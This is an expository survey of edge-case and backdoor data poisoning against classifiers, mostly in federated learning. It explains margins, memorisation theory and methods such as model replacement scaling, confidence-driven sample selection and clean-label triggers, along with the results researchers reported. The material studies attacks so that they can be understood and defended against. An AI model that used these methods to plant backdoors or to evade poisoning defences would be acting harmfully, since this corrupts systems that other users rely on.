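# Edge-case poisoning attacks on a classifier's rare and low-confidence inputs

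## Confidence, rare inputs and poisoned training data

An edge-case poisoning attack corrupts a classifier by adding unusual examples with wrong labels to its training data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. In the best-known demonstration, *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated attacker trained on photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". The rest of the training data came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes that includes many planes but no Southwest ones. The attacker wanted the model to classify Southwest planes as trucks and everything else as before.

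Wang and colleagues describe edge-case inputs as ones that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely or never occur in its training and test data. An attacker can change the model's predictions on these inputs partly because the model may score the right class only slightly above the others, and partly because the training data may hold few correctly labelled examples that resemble the target. The model's overall accuracy stays the same because such inputs are rare or absent in the test data.

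### Confidence and margin

A neural network with K classes computes one raw score for each class. These scores are its logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest s_k, and that largest value is its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition and shows that confidence can differ from accuracy. Predictions with confidence 0.8 are not guaranteed to be right 80% of the time. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy in this way at every confidence level. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, the average confidence of LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network had an average confidence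 well above its accuracy.

The margin is the gap between the logit of the predicted class and the logit of some other class. Since all the softmax values share one denominator, the margin between classes a and b depends only on the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{s_a}{s_b}$$

Suppose a model has three classes and an input belongs to class 1. If the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, an attacker who wants class 2 must raise its logit relative to that of class 1 by ln(0.98/0.01) = ln 98, or about 4.6, to make the two classes equally likely. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the attacker needs a shift of only ln(0.45/0.40) = ln 1.125, or about 0.12. Both predictions are correct and count equally toward accuracy, but changing the first requires a shift nearly forty times as large.

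Confidence and margin usually move together, but they are different quantities. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 give the same confidence as the second case but a margin of about 0.49, four times as wide. The margin also depends on the label the attacker wants. In the second case, class 3 is ln 3, or about 1.1, behind the top class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on the label in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, where they attacked individual CIFAR-10 images and tried every wrong class in turn. For pictures of ships, the average success rate was 67 per cent with the most difficult wrong class and 93 per cent with the easiest.

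Ordinary training widens a classifier's margin, the gap between its largest logit and the rest. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each training example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches one, so training goes on rewarding a wider margin long after the prediction is right. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021), a paper on calibration, attributes overconfidence to this widening. Common kinds of input get the effect many times over during training, while a rare kind gets only what carries over from examples that look somewhat like it.

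A margin describes the model's outputs, but a poisoner has to change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The same change in the weights can move a logit further for one input than for another. Xu and colleagues therefore define a "poisoning distance" in terms of the weights. They start from a clean model with weights w and compute the gradient g of the loss on the target input with the attacker's label attached. The poisoning distance is the smallest step size η at which the model with weights w − ηg gives the input that label. Two inputs with the same margin can have different poisoning distances, so the three-class example is only a guide to how hard an attack is.

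### Density and the tail

Density is how common inputs like a given one are in the data distribution. It is a property of the data, not the model, so retraining the network may change its confidence in a photograph but not the photograph's density. The tail is the low-density part of the distribution. Inputs in the tail may have little in common besides being rare, as with an unusual aircraft livery and an old-fashioned way of writing the figure 7.

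Wang and colleagues define edge cases by density alone. A set of labelled examples is a "p-edge-case" set if every input x in it satisfies

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for some small } p > 0$$

where P_X is the distribution of inputs. The definition puts no condition on the labels, and it does not mention confidence or margin. It leaves out p = 0, inputs that could never occur at all, because a defender can detect those more easily than inputs that are merely rare.

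Rarity matters because honest data can counteract the wrong labels. A simplified calculation makes this concrete. Suppose the training data contain a group of inputs that the model cannot tell apart, h of them with the correct label c and q of them with the attacker's label a. Their contribution to the cross-entropy loss is

$$-h\ln s_c - q\ln s_a$$

which is smallest when s_c = h/(h + q) and s_a = q/(h + q). At that point the margin in favour of the correct class is ln(h/q). A hundred honest examples against ten poisoned ones leave a margin of ln 10, about 2.3, and the attack fails however thin the margin was at the start. With no honest examples, the loss keeps falling as s_a approaches one, and enough training will overcome even a wide initial margin.

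The formula simplifies how real networks train. Real networks share features between inputs, so ordinary planes lend some support to the correct label for a Southwest plane, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Experiments still show an effect in the same direction. Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of their edge-case examples with correct labels. The attack weakened as the honest share grew in all five of their tasks, which included both text and images. They suggest that honest training "erases" the backdoor. The attack was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the examples, which is not very surprising because the formula gives a margin of zero when both sides have equal numbers.

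The explanation therefore involves both a small margin and low honest coverage, where honest coverage is the amount of correctly labelled data resembling the target that honest participants hold. These don't always occur together. For example, a model may barely tell a blurred cat from a dog even though honest participants hold thousands of similar, correctly labelled images. A rare input may also get a confident prediction.

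### Kinds of attack

Attacks on classifiers act either at test time or during training. In a test-time attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning attacks act during training. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial examples as exploiting the boundaries a model already has between classes, and backdoor attacks as shifting those boundaries.

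Poisoning attacks have several aims. Indiscriminate poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls availability poisoning, degrades the model on all inputs. An early attack of this kind added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email to a spam filter's training data, so the filter began to block legitimate email too. Such attacks usually show up in ordinary performance metrics. Targeted poisoning changes predictions only on a few chosen inputs, so it leaves little evidence in the overall metrics, as Xu and colleagues point out.

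An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily through label flipping, which NIST describes as inserting several examples with the wrong label so that the model learns that label. Much of the research on targeted poisoning assumes a weaker attacker, who can alter training images slightly but must leave their correct labels in place. Xu and colleagues tested these "clean-label" attacks, so their success rates do not apply directly to mislabelled planes.

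A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. In the classic version, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the patch. NIST includes the trigger in its definition of backdoor attacks and concludes that they are the only attacks that require control of both training and test data.

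Researchers on federated learning use "backdoor" more broadly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced "semantic" backdoors, which work on inputs that the attacker has not modified and may not know about. For example, a model might classify every car with a racing stripe as a bird. *XMAM* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious updates, lists the three typical threats in federated learning as trigger backdoors, semantic backdoors and edge-case backdoors, which rely on data that participants rarely hold. The Southwest attack would not count as a backdoor under NIST's definition. The closest category in NIST's taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, a form of targeted poisoning that affects a whole group of similar inputs.

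A defender who suspects a trigger can search for one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence, works only against pixel patterns. An edge-case attack may not add any pattern to find. It changes the model's behaviour on a natural kind of input, so a defender has to think of testing that kind of input to notice the change.

### One round of federated averaging

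Most experiments on edge-case attacks take place in federated learning, where many participants, or clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method with phones in mind, since phones hold photographs and typed messages that their owners would not want to upload. Their algorithm, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random set S of clients and sends them the current model weights w. Each client i trains the model on its own nᵢ examples, usually for a few passes, and sends back its new weights wᵢ. The server then moves the shared model by a weighted average of the changes:

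$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w), \qquad n_S = \sum_{i \in S} n_i$$

The CIFAR-10 experiment of Wang and colleagues had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. If all ten hold the same number of examples, a single attacker's update has a tenth of the weight. If the attacker's local training raises "truck" over "plane" by 5 logits on Southwest planes, and the nine honest updates leave those logits unchanged, the averaged model moves by roughly 0.5. This figure is approximate because logits do not change in proportion to weights. One such round erases a margin of 0.12, and about ten erase a margin of 4.6, provided that honest training does not undo the progress in between. It is unlikely to undo much, because the honest clients have no images of Southwest planes.

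The weights nᵢ are a weak point because the server relies on each client to report its own. If nine clients hold 500 examples each and the tenth falsely reports 4,500, the tenth gets half of the total weight. Some researchers avoid this by weighting every client equally, as *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does in its benchmark of federated backdoors. Others keep the unequal weights, and this difference is one of several reasons why results from different papers are hard to compare.

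In data poisoning, a malicious client changes its training examples but otherwise follows the protocol. In model poisoning, it directly manipulates its local training or the weights it returns, for instance by scaling up its update so that it outweighs the others. Model poisoning can be much more effective. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50 per cent accuracy on the backdoor with model poisoning, compared with 400 with data poisoning.

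The server cannot search for planes labelled "truck" because the method is designed to keep training examples on the client. It may not be able to inspect individual updates either. A single client's update can leak information about its private data, so many designs add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. Studies of defences often assume that the server has more information. Dao and colleagues, for example, give it every update unencrypted but no clean data for checking the model. A defence that compares clients with one another needs access to individual updates, so secure aggregation would rule it out.

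Each person's data reflect how that person uses the device, so no client is representative of the whole. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of the setting. Honest updates therefore differ from one another, and even a server that sees every update has difficulty telling whether an odd one comes from an attacker or from someone with unusual photographs.

### The two standard measures

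One of the two numbers researchers use to judge a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of target inputs that receive the attacker's label. For a backdoor with a trigger, *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of attacks that several clients carry out together, computes it over test inputs that carry the trigger and do not already belong to the attacker's class. For an edge-case attack without a trigger, the equivalent is the share of held-out photographs of Southwest planes, ones the attacker did not train on, that the model labels as trucks. If the photographs were not held out, a high score might show only that the model has memorised particular images. Studies have not always met this condition. Dao and colleagues found that the evaluation of Neurotoxin, a widely used attack, trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

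A clean model may already give some target inputs the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues found this in 1,135 of their 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, about one in eight, and excluded those cases. Success rates can also vary widely around the average. In another of their tests, on 100 images of planes, the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time overall. It succeeded in every trial for 59 per cent of the combinations of image and wrong class, but in fewer than four trials in ten for 17 per cent.

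In federated learning, it also matters when an attack's success is measured, because training continues after the attacker leaves. Lian and colleagues argue that success during the attack measures exposure, and that measuring persistence requires counting successes after further rounds with only honest clients. Twelve of the nineteen studies they review don't report this count.

The second measure, main-task accuracy, is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A successful backdoor leaves it almost unchanged, and edge-case attacks achieve this easily because they target rare inputs. If a kind of input makes up one ten-thousandth of the test data, a model that misclassifies all of them loses at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images shows a Southwest plane, so a model can classify every Southwest plane as a truck without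 losing any accuracy on that test.

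## How attackers find or make atypical inputs and mislabel them

An attacker who wants to teach a model the wrong label for a rare kind of input first needs examples of it. In the early federated experiments, these came from the benchmark dataset. Bagdasaryan and colleagues picked out 30 CIFAR-10 images of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of vertically striped walls. They labeled the attacker's copies "bird" and divided the data so that no honest participant had training images with the feature being tested. For testing, they held back three images of each kind and made 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of them, so each result is based on three original photographs.

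Some of these backdoors lasted longer than others. After a single round of attack, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars are closer to honest participants' data, so honest updates overwrite the wrong label sooner. They also found that word-prediction backdoors tended not to last as long if they depended on a common phrase such as "like driving".

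Wang and colleagues made rarity, previously a side observation, their rule for choosing targets. Their definition, P(x) ≤ p for some small p above zero, excludes impossible inputs, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a digit classifier, because methods already exist for flagging them. A digit in unusual handwriting is harder to flag because it is still a digit that the classifier is supposed to accept.

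This definition is hard to apply literally, because nobody knows P for photographs, and any particular photograph has a minute probability, even an ordinary picture of a plane. In practice, "rare" has to mean rare compared with other inputs in a particular dataset. Southwest planes are common at American airports, but they are edge cases for CIFAR-10 only because the people who compiled it happened not to include any. Wang and colleagues describe their examples as in-distribution data that the original datasets lack.

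### Five hand-made sets of rare inputs

Wang and colleagues assembled rare inputs by hand for five tasks. In the table, VGG and LeNet are image networks, and an LSTM is a network for word sequences.

| Training data and model | Clients in total (per round) | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, VGG-9 | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST handwritten digits, LeNet | 3,383 (30) | Sevens from ARDIS, a set of digits from old Swedish church records | "1" |
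| ImageNet photographs, VGG-11 | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | One of 1,000 classes, drawn at random |
| Sentiment140 tweets, LSTM | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets naming the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Reddit posts, LSTM | 80,000 (100 in the main text, 10 in the appendix) | Openings of sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

The sets are small. For CIFAR-10, the researchers downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes from Google Images and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. They put 196 in the training set and 49 in the test set, then added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which made 784 training and 196 test images. ARDIS supplied 660 training images of sevens, and the attacker used 66 of them, mixed with 100 ordinary EMNIST digits. There were 320 tweets, 200 for training and 120 for testing. For the Cretan costumes,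 the paper reports 167 downloaded photographs but only 67 for training and 33 for testing before rotation, which don't add up to 167.

The test set has 49 distinct planes, so each one accounts for about two percentage points of the attack success rate, and four rotated copies of a photograph are not four independent tests. This is still a broader test than one with three cars. The Reddit task has no held-out test. Its evaluation reuses the attacker's data, in which a sentence such as "Roads in Athens are terrible" appears 100 times after various ordinary sentences. The lack of a held-out test matters less here than it would for images, because someone attacking a word predictor may only want that one sentence completed.

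The wrong labels also differ in how plausible they are. A handwritten seven can look like a one, but a Cretan costume has nothing to do with a class drawn at random from ImageNet. The choice of wrong class made a large difference to success in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the five tasks probably differ in difficulty because of the labels' plausibility as well as the inputs' rarity. Wang and colleagues chose their inputs because they were absent from the datasets, without using the model's confidence.

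### Checking that an input is rare

Wang and colleagues also propose a way for an attacker to measure how rare a candidate input is. Just before a classifier computes its logits, its penultimate layer produces a list of numbers that summarises the input. Call this list φ(x). The attacker runs ordinary inputs through a trained network, collects their lists and fits a Gaussian mixture to them. This is a sum of bell-shaped clouds, one for each of the K classes:

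$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(\varphi(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k\big)$$

Cloud k has centre μ_k, a shape given by Σ_k and a share π_k of the data. An input whose features lie far from every cloud gets a low estimated density. The attacker can then drop candidates whose estimated density is too high.

The researchers tried the check with a classifier trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The MNIST test images had a much higher log density than the ARDIS digits, so they concluded that ARDIS could safely serve as an edge-case set.

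A conference reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that essentially any data from outside MNIST, perhaps even CIFAR images, would give the same result, and called the construction "loosely defined". The objection seems right, because the check can show only that an input's density is low, while the definition also requires it to be above zero. A picture of a frog would presumably pass as easily as a Swedish seven. The sevens count as edge cases because a person knows that people write them that way. Another reviewer asked whether the experimental sets are as improbable as the paper's theory assumes, and a comparison of two digit collections can't settle that.

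The check's density estimate also depends on the model, because φ(x) comes from the network. Retraining changes the estimate but not the density itself. A low estimate doesn't imply low confidence either. The logits are weighted sums of the numbers in φ(x), so an input far outside every cloud can still get high confidence if it lies in a direction that makes one logit very large.

The first reviewer also asked how the attack differed from the racing-stripe backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The mechanism is much the same, but the edge-case attack used rarity to select targets and took its examples from outside the benchmark, so nobody had to remove them from honest participants' data. Later researchers have treated the edge-case attack as a separate method. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) still includes it among the attacks it evaluates.

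### Getting the wrong label into a shared model

In federated learning, the server's averaging can weaken the effect of the wrong labels. An attacker who relies on data poisoning trains on a mixture of mislabelled rare inputs and correctly labelled ordinary ones, which keep the model accurate on everything else. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this, averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution and the model quickly lost the backdoor. Wang and colleagues had more success, and attributed the earlier failures to too few edge-case examples in the attacker's data.

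Model replacement, a form of model poisoning that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, gets around this problem. The attacker multiplies its change to the weights by enough to cancel the averaging. Suppose ten clients have equal weight, the shared model w has nearly converged and the nine honest clients therefore barely change it. If the attacker has trained a model w_a and submits ten times the difference, the new shared model is

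$$w + \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 10\,(w_a - w) = w_a$$

which is the attacker's own model. One such update raised accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100 per cent immediately, while data poisoning in a single round failed to introduce the backdoor at all. The rare inputs and their wrong labels can be the same in both kinds of attack. Model poisoning requires control over the client's software as well as its data.

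### Choosing samples by confidence

Most of the research on picking inputs by confidence comes from outside federated learning and concerns attacks with a trigger. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, consider an attacker who can read a training set and alter a small part of it before somebody else trains on it. The attacker first trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the model that the victim will later train. For an image with true class c and an attacker who wants class a, the score is the gap between two of the surrogate's softmax outputs:

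$$|s_c - s_a|$$

The attacker selects images with a small gap between the predicted probabilities of the true class and the attacker's class, a, then adds the trigger to them and changes their labels to a. An image with probabilities of 0.45 for its true class and 0.40 for a has a gap of 0.05, so the attacker would choose it over one with 0.98 and 0.01, which has a gap of 0.97.

This gap compares probabilities, whereas the margin compares logits, so the two can differ. Suppose the surrogate misclassifies an image, giving 0.97 to a third class, 0.029 to the true class and 0.001 to the attacker's class. The gap is 0.028, but the margin between the true class and the attacker's is ln 29, or about 3.4, so an image fairly far from the boundary would be scored as borderline. This is probably uncommon, since the surrogate was trained on the same images and classifies most of them correctly.

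He and colleagues want low-confidence images because they are easier to conceal. They found that most randomly chosen images lie near the centre of their own class in the network's feature space, and that once relabelled they stand apart from genuine members of the attacker's class. An image that already lies between the two classes stands out less. The researchers also work this out for a simplified case in which each class fills a disc of radius r. Let x be the position of the poisoned image relative to the centre of the attacker's class. As the amount of data grows, its squared distance from that class, measured in units of the class's own spread, tends to

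$$\frac{4\lVert x\rVert^2}{r^2}$$

The factor of four appears because a uniform disc has a variance of r²/4 in each direction. An image nearer to the attacker's class therefore looks less like an outlier.

The experiments compared this method with random choice and with a method called FUS, which ranks images by forgetting events. *BackWeak* (2025) explains a forgetting event as a training example that the model classifies correctly at one step and gets wrong at a later one. Each method poisoned 0.2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 100 of them, and the researchers ran every experiment five times. These are the average success rates, in per cent, with no defence in place and with a ResNet18 network as both surrogate and victim:

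| Trigger | Random choice | Forgetting events | Small confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNet) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 93.6 |
| Image blended over the whole picture (Blend) | 89.7 | 93.1 | 86.5 |
| Adaptive version of the blended image | 76.5 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| Adaptive version of the patch | 97.5 | 98.6 | 95.1 |

Low-confidence images gave the lowest success rate with all four triggers, between 2.4 and 6.3 percentage points below randomly chosen images. He and colleagues accept the lower rate because they aim to get past defences.

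These results have little bearing on edge-case attacks, because a triggered attack uses low-confidence images only to carry the trigger into the training data. The attacker wants the trigger to work on any image, and the test images are ordinary. In an edge-case attack, the mislabelled examples are of the same kind as the targets, so a thin margin directly reduces the change the attacker has to cause. Borderline images could be slightly worse at carrying a trigger and still be much easier to flip as targets. Borderline images also need not be rare.

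### Hard examples with correct labels

An input's difficulty matters more when the attacker cannot change labels. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wanted to avoid relabelled images because anyone who inspects them can see the mistake. They first tried adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, but this mostly failed. Even with a quarter of a class's images poisoned, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The model could already classify a bird from its ordinary features, so learning the trigger did little to reduce its training error.

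Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to produce realistic images from points in an abstract space. The researchers found the points that best reproduced a bird and, say, a dog, moved a short way from the first towards the second and generated the image at that position. The other method used an adversarial perturbation. Starting from an image x with correct label y, it searches within a small distance ε for the image on which a separately trained model has the highest loss:

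$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

Both methods kept the changes small enough for the label to look right to a person. With 75 perturbed images (1.5 per cent of a class), the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. The model's loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that the model relied on the trigger.

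The GAN images worked less well than the perturbed ones, although both were hard to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN images were too blurry. A blurry image contains little evidence for any class, so the model can fit its label by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the label, which then fails on a sharp test image of another class. A perturbed image contains evidence for a wrong class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to override it. When the researchers added random noise to the images instead, a little noise helped the attack and a lot weakened it, as expected if this explanation is right.

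Later researchers looked for images that are hard to begin with. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, give the attacker very little information. The attacker supplies the images for one class and sees no others, so it cannot train a surrogate on the whole task. It runs its images through a publicly available pretrained network and scores each one by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the same class:

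$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

where d is one minus the cosine similarity of two images' features. It then adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores. With a small patch on 5 per cent of one CIFAR-10 class, or 250 images, random choice gave a success rate of 31 per cent. The selected images gave 86 or 90 per cent, depending on the pretrained network. For a blended trigger the improvement was smaller, from 29 per cent to between 45 and 48. The method has since become a test case for defences, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) use three variants of it in *SAGE*, a study of data cleaning.

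The score in *Wicked Oddities* measures how isolated an image is and does not use any classifier's predictions, so it is closer to a measure of density than of confidence. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a standard measure of difficulty based on a trained classifier's prediction errors. For one CIFAR-10 class the correlation was 0.504, so each measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Rare images tend to be hard to classify, but many images are only rare or only hard.

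In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested three ways to choose texts from the attacker's class by confidence, measured as the probability that a surrogate model gives to the correct label. "Above50" takes texts with a probability just over one half, "Below50" takes those just under, and "Minimum" takes those with the lowest probability. Minimum generally worked best across three datasets and four kinds of model. The best carriers were therefore the texts least typical of their label, as measured by the surrogate, which often misclassified them. Texts that the surrogate classified correctly by a thin margin, which are most like edge-case targets, were usually not the best choice.

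Two studies show the limits of forgetting events as a measure of difficulty. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) adds a second criterion, the variety of wrong classes that the model confuses an image with, and reports that greater variety raises the success of a patch trigger. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) found that every sample in a code defect detection task had zero, one or two forgetting events, so ranking samples by this count produces many ties.

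In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether attackers should look for difficult samples at all, at least when they can change labels. They argue that scoring samples one by one, by confidence or any other measure, tends to pick many that resemble each other. Their method divides the candidate images into one cluster for each image the attacker will poison, which was 20 for CIFAR-10, and takes the image nearest the centre of each cluster. Across three datasets and two triggers, its success rate averaged 96.3 per cent, and it beat the best other method in each setting by an average of 4.6 points.

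An image at the centre of a cluster is about as typical of its neighbours as possible, so this result looks like the opposite of the one in *Wicked Oddities*. The labels probably explain the difference. If the attacker leaves the labels alone, the model can already predict an ordinary image's label from its content, so the trigger helps only with odd images. If the attacker changes the labels, the content of every poisoned image conflicts with its label, and the trigger helps with all of them. Unusual images then have no special advantage, and it makes sense to spread a small poisoning budget over many kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues give much the same reason why attacks that change labels are generally more effective.

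### Found and made inputs compared

Generative models can also produce mislabelled inputs directly. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this to attack federated systems that sort industrial images, for instance by whether a product has a defect. It uses a conditional GAN, in which a generator makes an image for a requested label and a discriminator judges whether the image is real and matches the label. The attacker trains the discriminator on images from a source class labelled as the target class. The generator then learns to produce images that look like the source class when given the target label.

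Liu and colleagues report that *PoiCGAN* has an average success rate 83.97 per cent higher than that of earlier methods and reduces accuracy on the main task by up to 8.87 per cent. A loss near 8.87 per cent would be easy to notice, whereas the Southwest attack can avoid any loss on the CIFAR-10 test set. One reason for the difference is that *PoiCGAN* targets a whole class of ordinary images, which the normal tests cover. A generator can produce as many poisoned images as the attacker wants, but those images aren't necessarily edge cases.

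Editing images falls between finding atypical inputs and making them. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, for example to make a person appear to wear black sunglasses, which then serve as the trigger in a federated attack. The edited training images are artificial, but people also wear black sunglasses in real photographs, so photos of people who have never heard of the attack could trigger the backdoor.

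Inputs that attackers find are more realistic than those they make. A model will receive photographs of Southwest planes in normal use, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything when it does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Doing this after training would require visibly altering hundreds of billboards, while a backdoor would affect every car that runs the model. Inputs with an added patch occur only when someone adds the patch. The perturbed images of Turner and colleagues never need to occur in use, since their only purpose is to make the model learn the trigger during training.

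Making inputs gives the attacker more control than finding them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker can pick a feature that nobody else has, such as a special hat, and so decide when the backdoor acts. An artificial pattern gives the same control, and adding one to ordinary images can make them behave like rare ones because no honest participant has images with that pattern. Honest participants do have correctly labelled examples of common natural features, and training on these can weaken the attack, so the natural inputs best suited to a lasting attack are ones that few participants see. Wang and colleagues accept that such failures will be infrequent and affect few users, and expect them to fall mostly on small groups, such as people whose dress or handwriting is uncommon in the training data.

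## The case that a model able to learn rare inputs can be poisoned on them

A classifier can serve people with uncommon dress or handwriting only if it learns from the few examples of them in its training data. The training algorithm receives each example as an input and a label, neither of which shows whether the person who supplied it was honest. If a few correctly labelled examples can teach the model a rare kind of input, a few wrongly labelled ones should be able to teach it the attacker's label, as long as no honest examples contradict them. On this view, a better server could not simply fix the weakness, because the attack relies on the model's ability to learn from a few examples, and removing that ability would also make the model less accurate on honest users' rare inputs.

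### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

The theoretical support comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which seeks to explain why neural networks fit training examples that look useless. Large networks typically reproduce 95 to 100 per cent of their training labels, including plainly wrong ones, even when their accuracy on new data is much lower. Textbook theory treats this as overfitting, which should make a model worse.

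Feldman first gives memorisation an exact meaning. Let A be a training algorithm, S a set of labelled examples, and S∖i the same set without example i. The amount by which A memorises the label of example i is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where h is the trained model and the probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the choice of initial weights. Suppose a network gives a photograph its training label in 95 per cent of runs when the photograph is in the training data and in 20 per cent of runs when it is not. The memorisation value is then 0.75. An ordinary picture of a plane scores near zero because the other planes already settle its label. The definition concerns only labels, so a network can memorise an example in this sense without storing the image.

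The next step in the argument is to treat each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples contains just one example from many of them. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of the data. More inputs like them will turn up in use, and memorising the label improves accuracy on those inputs. Others come from subpopulations so rare that the model will almost never be given another input from them. One example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so an algorithm can only get the benefit in the first case by memorising the useless examples too.

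Feldman proves this in a simple model where each subpopulation is a single point and the algorithm cannot work out the point's label without seeing it. If α is the frequency of a point, the expected cost of failing to fit an example that appears once is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

τ₁ is the average frequency of a point, given that it appeared exactly once among n examples. Every algorithm's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ for each such example it fails to fit.

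Feldman calculates how much accuracy a classifier loses by not fitting rare examples, using n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible points whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common point has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples appear only once, and failing to fit one adds at least 0.47/n to the error. With ten classes, an algorithm that guesses on these examples is wrong nine times in ten, so it loses about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best achievable error in this setting is about 15 per cent. Feldman also shows that if hardly any groups have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring the examples that appear only once barely increases the error.

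The theory also covers wrong labels. Let κ be the probability, given all the other data, that an observed label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. The penalty for not fitting a single example is then κτ₁. As long as κ is positive, the best strategy is to fit the label, even though some fitted labels will be wrong. In a common group, however, a mislabelled example has neighbours that reveal the correct label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. The theory therefore predicts that poisoning should work on inputs with few honest examples nearby and fail on inputs with many.

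This theorem doesn't fully cover edge-case attacks, though. A clean model would normally classify a Southwest plane correctly, so κ may well be negative for the label "truck", and an ideal learner would then reject that label. Feldman also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, while an attacker can supply hundreds of related examples with the same error. The theorem supports the claim that accurate learning requires accepting some wrong labels when the rest of the data don't determine the right one. It doesn't imply that a model must be vulnerable when the rest of the data clearly indicate the right label, so whether real networks are vulnerable in that case has to be tested by experiment.

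### How much a single example can change

Feldman's model is too abstract to test directly, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for its consequences in real datasets. To measure memorisation, they trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. They trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data, because leaving out one example at a time would have required millions of training runs. For any training example, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it. The same comparison shows how much that example affects predictions on each test image.

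About 32 per cent of ImageNet training examples had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised examples were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

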